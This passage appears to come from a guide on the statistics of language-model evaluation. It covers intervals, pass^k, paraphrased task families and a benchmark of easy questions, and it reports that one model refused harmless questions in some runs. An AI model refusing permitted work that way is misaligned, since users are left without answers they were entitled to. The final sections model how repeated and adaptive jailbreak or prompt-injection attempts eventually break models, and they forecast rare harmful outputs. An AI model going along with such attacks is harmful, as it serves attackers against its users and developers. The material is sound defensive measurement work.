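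Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula available in standard software, or a Bayesian interval. For 8 successes in 10 runs, the usual method gives an interval of 55% to 105% for the success rate p, even though p cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval is 49% to 94%. Raising both ends of the Wilson interval to the eighth power gives an interval of 0.3% to 63% for pass^8, the probability that eight runs all succeed.

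*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer support agent with simulated customers of different personalities. On one task, it reports a pass rate of 50% with some personalities and 100% with others. But the test had only 19 conversations across five tasks, or about four per task. Even four passes out of four would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%, so the difference may be luck.

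### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of the success rate p is before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the average of the updated distribution after c successes in n runs is (c + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes in five runs give 6/7, or about 0.86, instead of 1. The middle 95% of the updated distribution is called a 95% credible interval, and it has a width above zero even when every run succeeds.

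Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, average these task estimates over the benchmark. If m is the estimate for a task, the variance of the average is

Σ m(1 − m) / ((n + 3) × M²), summed over the tasks

When each task has the same number of runs, the Bayesian version's average ranks models in the same order as the plain success rate. The Bayesian version also adds an uncertainty range that works with few runs.

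Hariri and colleagues tested how quickly model rankings settle, using 11 models and four sets of competition mathematics problems. They ran each model 80 times on each problem and treated the ranking by average success rate over all 80 runs as correct. On one contest, the ranking by average success settled after 44 runs per problem, while the ranking by the best version of pass@k took about 70. On another, the ranking by average success took 27 runs and the pass@k ranking about 49. On a third, AIME 2025, even the ranking by average success often kept changing up to the 80th run. The ranking by pass^k also approached the final ranking more slowly than the ranking by average success did.

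This comparison favours the average, because the average over 80 runs defined the correct answer. But the average also settled fastest in a simulation where the true success rates were known and all the metrics eventually gave the same ranking. The average is therefore the better metric for ranking models by typical performance, and evaluators who need pass^k should expect to do more runs.

The simulation also shows that detecting small differences takes many runs. Two models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on the same 30 questions. With 80 runs per question, the better model scored higher 84% of the time, and raising that to 95% took about 199 runs per question. These figures account only for run-to-run noise, because the variance formula above treats the questions as fixed. Showing that one model is better on other, similar questions would take many more than 30 questions.

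The same approach can estimate pass^k. In the example with ten runs and p = 0.8, a uniform prior gives pass^8 estimates of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.17 after 10, 9 and 8 successes. The estimates average 0.22, above the true value of 0.168, but their typical error is 0.17, a little over half that of the counting method, so they are more useful for judging a single task. The counting method is safer for an average over hundreds of tasks, because averaging cancels its errors but doesn't remove the bias from the prior.

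A prior also makes it possible to estimate pass^k when k is larger than n, but the estimate can depend almost entirely on the prior. After five successful runs, a uniform prior gives an estimate of 0.06 for pass^100. If the evaluator instead assumes beforehand that half of all tasks never fail, and that p is uniform for the rest, the estimate is 0.87.

Evidence from related models can provide a more realistic prior. In another simulation by Hariri and colleagues, using a few runs from a model's previous version improved the ranking when the new version had few runs, but using sixteen old runs per question made the ranking worse when the new version had more.

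### Comparing two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each task. The average of these M differences estimates the gap between the models, and the standard error of that estimate is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √M. This paired comparison is usually more precise than comparing two separate averages, because a task that is hard for both models no longer adds noise.

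Pairing works best when combined with repeated runs. Wang calculates that on the 164 programming problems Chen and colleagues used for Codex, two models with success rates near 50% must differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable if each is run once and the results are not paired. Pairing alone or averaging many runs alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes the effect of the tasks' shared difficulty and averaging removes the luck of individual runs, so using only one of them leaves a large source of noise.

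Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, when both models in a pair were compared on the same tasks, run-to-run noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of tasks. Averaging over repeated runs is therefore often worthwhile. All the data came from tests that score whether answers are correct, so the pattern may not hold for refusals or other behaviour.

Hariri and colleagues suggest declaring a winner only when the two models' intervals don't overlap. This is cruder than testing the difference directly. For two equally precise estimates, it requires a gap of 3.9 standard errors, whereas a direct test requires 2.8, and pairing usually lowers that further.

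Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues adapted paired tests to stability. McNemar's test looks at tasks that changed status between two conditions. If g tasks went from unreliable to always solved and l tasks went the other way, the test statistic is

(g − l)² / (g + l)

In McNemar's test, a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A net gain of 20 tasks is convincing if 20 improved and none got worse, because the statistic is 20. The same gain is weak evidence if 210 improved and 190 got worse, because the statistic is 1.

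McNemar's test of always-solved tasks ignores a task that improves from one success in three runs to two. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can detect such changes because it ranks tasks by how much their success counts changed. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues clarified the instructions for Kimi K2.5, the net gain of nine always-solved tasks was not significant, but the rise in success counts was. The Wilcoxon result shows that Kimi succeeded more often, but not that it became more consistent.

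According to Milletarì and Kundu, the reinforcement learning that made Qwen3.8-27B more dependable raised its average success rate on 104 banking tasks from 47.9% to 62.4%, a gain of 14.5 points with a standard error of 1.2. The separate averages have standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points, which would give the gain a standard error of 4.5 if the comparison were unpaired.

The 1.2 points match what the published figures imply for run-to-run noise alone. The training clearly helped on those 104 tasks, but the gain on other banking tasks is less certain, because 69 tasks improved and 28 got worse. Across all the business tasks, the changes in pass@5 and pass@20 were not significant. This supports Milletarì and Kundu's view that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

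### More tasks or more runs

For a fixed total number of runs, the average success rate is most precise when every run uses a different task. With R total runs and n runs per task, there are M = R/n tasks, and the variance of the average is (nV + W)/R, where V is the variance in success rate between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. This is smallest at n = 1.

Consider two models whose values of p are evenly spread and have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks. With 198 tasks and one run per task, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 12.9 points. Ten runs per task improve this to 6.8 points. The same 1,980 runs per model on 1,980 different tasks would improve it to 4.1 points. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 for the first two figures, having used 1/9 for a between-task variance that works out at 1/12.)

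New tasks are rarely free, because somebody has to write them and check their graders. If preparing a task costs as much as t runs, the total cost is M(t + n). Minimising the variance for a given cost gives the best number of runs per task:

n = √(t × W/V)

Let p be the probability that the behaviour appears in a single run of a task. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the ratio of the within-task variance W to the between-task variance V is 2, and ten runs per task are justified when a task costs as much as 50 runs. A small pilot can estimate both variances for a particular model. If the behaviour appears in c of a task's n runs, W is the average over tasks of c(n − c)/(n(n − 1)), and V is the variance of c/n between tasks minus W/n.

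Measuring agreement between runs requires at least two runs per task, and measuring pass^k requires at least k. Going far beyond the minimum often reduces precision if it means using fewer tasks. For example, if the probability of success on each task, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, a budget of 400 runs gives pass^4 a standard error of 4.0 points with 100 tasks and four runs each, but 4.6 points with 50 tasks and eight runs each. Using fewer tasks with more runs can improve precision when the tasks are very similar. If p is 0.8 on every task, 800 runs give a slightly more precise estimate of pass^8 when split into 80 tasks with ten runs each than into 100 tasks with eight.

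A reasonable rule is to choose k from the intended use, run every available task k times, and use the remaining runs on new tasks if they are affordable. Otherwise, the remaining runs should go to existing tasks until W/n is small compared with V. With k = 8 and 2,000 runs, an evaluator can run 250 tasks eight times each, which gives a standard error for pass^8 of at most 3.2 percentage points. If only 100 tasks exist, each can have 20 runs. An evaluator who needs to rule out rare failures on one particular job should instead use all the runs on that job, because showing that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take more than 2,000 runs.

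## Testing with reworded versions of the same task

A model that refuses a third payment extension in all 20 runs may still grant it when another customer words the request differently. Repeating the original message can't reveal this. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes of interest from the same experimental data. Rerunning a prompt gave highly stable lists, but two prompts with nearly the same meaning gave different lists. The prompts also differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been right to treat them differently. A fair test needs a task family, which is a task plus variants that should be equally answerable.

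### Building a task family

The evaluator starts with a seed task whose correct result is clear. (The term is unrelated to the random seeds that control sampling.) The evaluator then changes details that shouldn't affect the result. In the insurance case, these include the customer's name and tone, the order of the sentences, the layout and the spelling. The two earlier payment arrangements must stay, because the correct decision depends on them.

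A paraphrase of a task keeps its meaning and therefore its answer. A looser variant tests the same skill with new details, so its answer may change. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses looser variants. For example, one original task is to name the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. A variant uses a different picture, and the task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. If a model fails only one of these, the cause could be the wording, the picture or the counting. Paraphrases are better for isolating the effect of wording, while looser variants show whether a skill holds more widely.

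Evaluators often have a language model write the variants, which then need checking. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put each paraphrase through three filters:

1. It must share less than 80% of its words with the original, so that it is a real rewording.
2. A language model must judge that both versions ask for exactly the same information.
3. A second model, trained to recognise when one sentence implies another, must find that each version implies the other.

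Human annotators then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The remaining errors matter for strict scores, because if 5% of paraphrases are faulty, about 23% of families with five paraphrases contain at least one faulty paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues repeated the check with several judges and reached the same conclusions.

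Typos and stray characters need a different test because they change the text without rephrasing it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes nothing needed to reach it. As a useful safeguard, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) excludes a paraphrase if either of two judges rejects it, and never uses the tested models' answers to decide which paraphrases to keep.

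In a human review of 251 families, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 for problems such as ambiguity, wrong reference answers or variants that no longer matched the original task. They had deliberately collected questions that models failed, which probably made the discarded share unusually high, since a correct answer is marked as a failure when the reference answer is wrong.

### Four ways to score a family

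Suppose an assistant receives the payment request in four wordings, ten times each, and correctly refuses 10, 10, 9 and 6 times.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over variants | 35/40 | 0.88 | Predicting how often ordinary users get the right result |
| Best–worst spread | 1.0 − 0.6 | 0.40 | Seeing how much a result depends on the evaluator's choice of wording |
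| Worst variant | 6/10 | 0.60 | Planning for the least favourable wording |
| All variants right, one run each | 1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 | Judging whether users can rely on the behaviour however they phrase the request |

The average should give more weight to common wordings. If only one customer in fifty writes in the fourth style, the model's success rate of six in ten on that style has little effect on the total number of mistakes.

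"Worst variant" can mean two things when a test has many tasks. The first is the lowest overall score of any prompt template (the fixed text that surrounds every question), which suits a developer who has to choose a single template. The second is the score on the worst wording of each task, averaged over tasks. Suppose a model fails a different tenth of the questions with each of ten templates. Every template scores 90%, but every question has a wording the model fails, so the second score is zero. With one run per variant, the second score is the share of tasks the model gets right in every variant.

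Adding variants, like adding runs, tends to lower the strict scores and also widens the spread, so every model should be tested on the same number of variants.

### Separating wording from chance

Chance produces a gap between the best and worst variants even if rewording has no effect, just as the coding agents' scores differed by up to 6 points across identical runs. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore requires the effect of a changed prompt to exceed the variation from rerunning the original. If the claim is that one specific change matters, such as making a patient sound uncertain, its effect should also exceed that of an ordinary paraphrase. Some effects in the paper's medical tests passed the first check but not the second.

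*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) subtracts the chance variation instead, much as an evaluator does when estimating the variance between tasks. It counts a negative result as zero. In the payment example, the variance between the four wordings' success rates is 0.036. Chance accounts for 0.011 of this, calculated as p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average success rate and n is the number of runs per wording (ten). The remaining 0.025 corresponds to a standard deviation of 16 percentage points due to wording.

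The worst variant's score has a similar problem, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually below that variant's true score. To avoid this, an evaluator can use half the runs to identify the worst variant and the other half to score it.

### How much wording matters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) that changing a prompt's formatting could move the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) used ten paraphrases of each request and averaged the worst result from each set. Larger models did better on average but were no more robust.

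Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, traced much of this sensitivity to how answers were graded. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, they first took the option Gemma-2 gave the highest probability as its answer. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged Gemma-2's written answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

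This evidence is more conclusive for average scores than for individual tasks. Human graders also marked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates, and the mark changed at least once between templates for 27% of them.

Faghih and colleagues found the same contrast in 13 models from 2025 or earlier. Paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy by less than five points, but up to 47% of families had conflicting results. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the original questions right and 89.7% on average across wordings, and 15% of families had mixed results. Average accuracy changed little because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The Princeton study's rewording ratio can miss instability for the same reason. Faghih and colleagues attribute the differences to wording because they ran the models at temperature zero. But identical requests can get different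 answers even at temperature zero, so some of the conflicts might also have appeared if they had rerun the original question.

Romanou and colleagues tested more kinds of change on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points four of their eight models lost under the most damaging change of each kind.

| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
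|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may make a question easier by standardising the language when it rewrites the question. If so, tests that rely on machine-written paraphrases understate the effect of real users' wording. However, each figure is the worst of several single runs, so some of the measured harm is due to chance.

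Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correct answers into parts due to differences between questions and changes in the prompt. Prompt changes accounted for about half the variance for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. They treat these shares as upper limits because they ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of wording from chance.

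Rewording is more likely to change the ranking of models when their scores are close. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions. Scores fell, but the ranking stayed fairly stable. The models' average accuracies ranged from 24% to 87%, so many were too far apart to change places. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, a single kind of change altered the ranking of six models in 63% of cases, though that figure includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places.

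Some behaviour seems to be stable under rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* asked models whether they would deal first with a living being or an object, such as a dog in a waterproof coat or an unframed watercolour, both out in the rain. Across 262 reworded prompts, with four runs of each, none of four models showed a statistically reliable shift. The test compared averages, so opposite changes on individual prompts could have cancelled out.

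### Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions

Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues released on 24 November 2026, measures consistency and robustness together. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, and each family contains one seed prompt and three variants. Most families use images. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each answer with a reference answer.

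Their main score, family pass^4, estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it attempts each of the four prompts four times. If c of the six runs of a prompt succeed, then

family pass^4 = product over the four prompts of C(c,4) / C(6,4)

A prompt contributes 1 if all six runs succeed, 1/3 if one fails, 1/15 if two fail and 0 if three or more fail. A single failure in a family's 24 runs therefore cuts the family's score to 1/3. The published figure is the average score across the 136 families.

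The five best models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%. Their family pass@4, the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds, was 100%. But their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%.

A score that requires 16 successes will inevitably fall somewhat. If every run had an independent 98% chance of success, four runs would all succeed 92% of the time, and sixteen would 72% of the time. The table compares each model's result with two baselines. The first is pass@1 raised to the 16th power, which assumes that all runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. The second is the average pass^4 of single prompts raised to the fourth power, which allows results to repeat on one prompt but assumes they are independent between prompts. All figures are percentages.

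| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 per prompt | 16 independent runs | Four independent prompts | Actual family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 70 | 90 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 65 | 84 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 59 | 84 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 59 | 81 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 49 | 77 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 34 | 70 | 73.7 |
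| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 23 | 59 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | below 1 | 8 | 18.6 |

Every model does far better than the first baseline, which means that its failures tend to recur on the same prompts. The leading models are only slightly above the second, so failing one prompt is weak evidence that a model will fail the others in the family. For these models, trying a new variant reveals more than running an old one again. (The 95% intervals for the top five are about 4 to 6 points either side, so their exact order is uncertain.)

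GPT-6.2 Astra, the clearest case, solved 97.9% of prompts at least once in four tries and 97.5% every time. Nearly all of its shortfall comes from a few prompts that it consistently gets wrong. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from prompts that it failed in only some runs.

Family pass@4 counts a single success on any of the four prompts, so it doesn't show that a model can solve the other three. This weakens Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that the leading models rarely lack the ability to solve these tasks, which they base on family pass@4 being close to 100%. For individual prompts, pass@4 among the top five models was 97.0% to 98.4%, which leaves the equivalent of 9 to 16 prompts unsolved after four tries.

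Some variants also seem to be harder than others in the same family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. Kelly and colleagues found that seeds and variants were similarly difficult on average, which rules out a general problem with the variants but not a few unusually hard ones. People attempted only the seeds, so there is no direct evidence that they would find each variant as easy as its seed.

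### Where the failures were

About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Many wrong answers were close to the correct one. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 was 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but 69.9% on vision tasks.

More reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

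In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise. For example, a model might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though a crucial detail is different. Rewording alone would not catch this error, because it appears only when the correct answer changes. Task families built to detect memorised answers therefore need variants with different correct answers.

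Refusals accounted for only 3% of failures, but they have a larger effect on a strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless.

### How the exam chose its questions

Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that models had failed, so the scores are not failure rates for easy questions in general. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and they applied the same kind of filter to variants with a panel of seven models. When a family had no flawed variant to remove, they cut it from five prompts to four by dropping the redundant variant that models passed most often.

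A question that each panel model gets right 99.9% of the time has only a 2% chance of producing a failure in the seed filter's 20 tries. If each model gets it right 90% of the time, the chance is 88%. The exam therefore has a much higher share of troublesome questions than everyday use would. To estimate how often models fail easy questions in practice, an evaluator would have to sample real requests without selecting for failure.

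Even people make mistakes on these "easy" tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept only seeds that at least three of four people solved without tools, but 9% of individual answers on those seeds were still wrong, mostly because of slips. If such slips were independent, a person who tried each of the four prompts in a family once would get all four right only about 68% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8% of single answers right, so it may already be more reliable on these tasks than an unaided person.

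Selection affects some comparisons between models too. GPT-5.5 was on the panel and has a family pass^4 of 51.7%, compared with 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of that difference may arise because questions that GPT-5.5 and the other panel models failed were more likely to be included in the exam. Comparisons among the newer models are fairer, since 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions. Even so, the panel for variants had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam may contain fewer questions that are hard for OpenAI's models in particular.

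## Resistance to repeated attack attempts

An attacker can keep trying until one attempt works, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's testing) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, provides an example. Anthropic sent Mythos 5.1, working as a coding agent, 61 malicious requests ten times each. The model refused in 90.3% of the 610 runs, which leaves about 59 without a refusal. Those 59 runs could come from as few as six requests or as many as 59 different requests, so an attacker who sent every request ten times would get past the model on between 10% and 97% of them.

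### Three models that each give way 1% of the time

Let q be the chance that a single attempt on a given request succeeds. The attack success rate at k attempts, or ASR@k, is the share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Three imaginary models each give way on 1% of single attempts, but they differ in how the risk is spread:

- **Even:** q is 0.01 for every request.
- **Varied:** q follows a Beta(0.2, 19.8) distribution across requests. Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and the mean of Beta(α, β) is α/(α + β), here 0.2/20 = 0.01. About half the requests have a q below 1 in 900, while about one in twenty has a q above 5%.
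- **Concentrated:** q is 1 for 1% of requests and 0 for the rest.

The table gives the share of requests that an attacker breaks.

| Attempts per request | Even | Varied | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 30% | 1% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | 55% | 1% |
| 10,000 | above 99.9% | 71% | 1% |

A test with ten attempts per request would hardly distinguish the even model from the varied one. With 1,000 attempts per request, an attacker succeeds on almost every request against the even model but on only about half of them against the varied one.

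The best defence also depends on how the risk is spread. The developer of the concentrated model can look for the few weak requests and train the model to refuse them, but limiting the number of attempts would not help. The even model has no especially weak requests to find, so blocking users after a few suspicious attempts would help much more.

### Why attacks on a varied set slow down

The chance that a single request is still unbroken after k attempts is

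(1 − q)^k ≈ e^(−qk)

The approximation holds when q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small. The chance that the model remains unbroken shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, so even when q is small, an attacker who makes far more than 1/q attempts is almost certain to succeed.

In a varied set, the easy requests break first, leaving the harder ones. After k attempts, the attacker has broken nearly every request with q far above 1/k and almost none with q far below it, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with q below 1/k. If q follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, the share of requests with q below a small value x is proportional to x^α. The unbroken share is therefore proportional to k^(−α), which is a power law. Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−α), which is 0.63 for the varied model, where α is 0.2.

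The exact formula follows from updating the distribution after each failure, as in the Bayesian estimates described earlier. Among requests that have withstood j attempts, q follows a Beta(α, β + j) distribution, so the next attempt succeeds with an average probability of α/(α + β + j). For the varied model, this is 1% on the first attempt and 0.17% on the hundredth. Multiplying the chances of failure gives

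ASR@k = 1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)]

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a simpler form for large k:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The part in square brackets is 1.81 for the varied model. At 100 attempts, the simpler form gives 28%, where the exact answer is 30%. At 1,000 attempts, both give 55%.

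Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, although they write that it grows rapidly. A small α means that many requests are almost unbreakable, so the unbroken share shrinks slowly.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Making thousands of attempts on every request is expensive. Feng and colleagues instead make n attempts on each and choose the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. They then start from the measured ASR@n and extend it along the power law:

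ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α

For the varied model, 69.5% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts. Multiplying this by 0.63 gives a prediction of 44% unbroken after 1,000 attempts. The predicted attack success rate is therefore 56%, close to the true 55%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three automated attack methods, two models and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses the observed success rate c/n as q, had an average error of 12.04 points. It does worse because it sets q to zero for any request with no successes in 100 attempts, and so predicts that further attempts will never succeed.

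The average error is small partly because the attacker broke more than 95% of requests by 1,000 attempts in half of the combinations, which left little room for a large error. The largest miss was 6 points, with a prediction of 82.5% and a result of 88.6%. An error that is small in points can still be large relative to the share of requests that remain unbroken. For one combination, the prediction was 96.4% and the result 98.7%, so the predicted unbroken share was nearly three times the real one. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is more dangerous for a defender than predictions that are too high.

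The ranking of attacks changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was ahead of another on single attempts but had fallen behind by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, it had broken 75% of requests and the other method 93%. Rankings of models can reverse in the same way. If one model has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, and another always fails on 2% of requests and never on the rest, the first is half as likely to fail on a single attempt but more likely to have failed at least once after three.

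Predictions from only a few attempts can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the risk per attempt varied across cases according to a Beta distribution fitted to the first two figures, the success rate at 100 attempts would be about 85%. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, it would be 99%. The first ten attempts mostly break the easier cases, so they provide little evidence about the hard cases that determine the later results.

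### Why no single power law holds

Biroli (2026) challenges the power law itself in *Escaping Alignment*. Biroli attacked small models with downloadable weights, making up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests. Under a power law, the exponent stays the same however many attempts the attacker makes. But the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. A forecast with a fixed exponent will therefore underestimate the attacker, as most of Feng and colleagues' predictions did.

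Biroli's explanation is that q roughly follows a log-normal distribution across requests, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution with the same general shape, so the unbroken share eventually falls faster than any fixed power of k.

To test this, Biroli fitted both distributions to a small grid of attempts and used them to predict the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts. The log-normal predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and the Beta predictions by 1.7 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 1.9 for one with 7 billion. For the smaller model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, so the choice matters most for long extrapolations. The log-normal fit used 100 variants of each request and 300 responses to each variant, far more data per request than the 100 attempts in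 the test by Feng and colleagues.

The curve changes again when only the hardest requests are left, and becomes exponential. Suppose a test has two requests, one with q = 0.1 and one with q = 0.01. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken the first, and the second has a 37% chance of remaining unbroken, so the expected unbroken share is 18%. From then on, each further 100 attempts multiplies that share by 0.37, as it would for a single request, because the first request contributes almost nothing to it.

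Other researchers had reported that attack success switches to exponential growth at large budgets. Biroli found the same switch in the full set of 400 requests, and it came sooner in smaller subsets. This suggests that the switch comes from the limited size of the test set rather than from a property of the model. At that stage the forecast depends on one or two of the hardest requests, so adding or removing a single request could change it substantially.

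These experiments covered only models with up to 9 billion parameters, and most used an attack that requires access to the model's internal calculations. One grader judged 4.4% of the responses harmful and another judged only 0.3% of them harmful, so the absolute rates are unreliable, but the exponent drifted upwards with both graders. An evaluator can safely report the measured curve up to the largest number of attempts made. Feng and colleagues' results give some support to a tenfold extrapolation, but a hundredfold one depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

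### Forecasting behaviour that never appeared in the test

After release, a model receives far more requests than any test contains, and some may trigger behaviour that never appeared in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates this risk from the most dangerous prompts in the test. The evaluator can use the model's token probabilities to calculate the probability of a specific harmful output or keyword without waiting for the model to produce it, even if that probability is one in a million.

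The method converts each probability q to a score, −ln(−ln q). Using only the highest-scoring prompts, it then fits a straight line between this score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extending the line gives a forecast of the worst prompt's score in a larger set of prompts. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln q for the worst prompt by the same factor.

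Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a q of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a q of one in 10,000. The value of −ln q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing −ln q by 1.5 for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts gives the following forecast.

| Number of prompts | −ln q for the worst prompt | Chance of the behaviour on that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
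| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would probably never see the behaviour. But among a million similar prompts, the worst one would trigger it about once in 15 tries.

The forecasts worked well for behaviours that had not appeared during evaluation. Forecasts based on a log-normal distribution were much worse. They moderately underestimated the probabilities for the most dangerous prompts, and therefore severely underestimated how many prompts would exceed a given risk.

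This does not contradict Biroli's finding that a log-normal distribution worked well. Biroli's curves at large budgets depend on the requests that are hardest to break, whereas these forecasts depend on the prompts most likely to cause trouble, and a distribution can fit one end of the data but not the other. The forecasts also assume that later prompts resemble the test prompts, but an attacker will look for prompts that don't.

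### Fixed attacks, random attempts and adapting attackers

The conclusions that an attack test supports depend on how the evaluator chooses each new attempt.

| Design | How the next attempt is chosen | What a low success rate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | From a list of recorded attacks | The model resists those attacks |
| Independent random attempts | By the same random method each time, ignoring earlier results | The model resists that method at the tested number of attempts, and perhaps somewhat beyond |
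| Adapting attacker | Using what earlier attempts revealed | The model withstood this attacker, with this access and budget |

The formulas for ASR@k apply only to independent random attempts. A fixed set of attacks eventually runs out, and repeating old ones measures only the model's randomness. An attacker who learns from failures can raise q from one attempt to the next, so a curve fitted to the early attempts may greatly underestimate the success rate of later ones. Biroli explicitly excludes such attacks from the log-normal model.

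A fixed set of attacks is still useful for comparing models and for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. A high success rate is clear evidence of a problem, because anyone could reuse those attacks. But a low rate is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who adapts, because developers can train it to recognise known attacks without making it resist new ones, and the attacker can try attacks outside the set. Anthropic warns in the Fable 5.1 system card that fixed sets can create a false sense of security for this reason.

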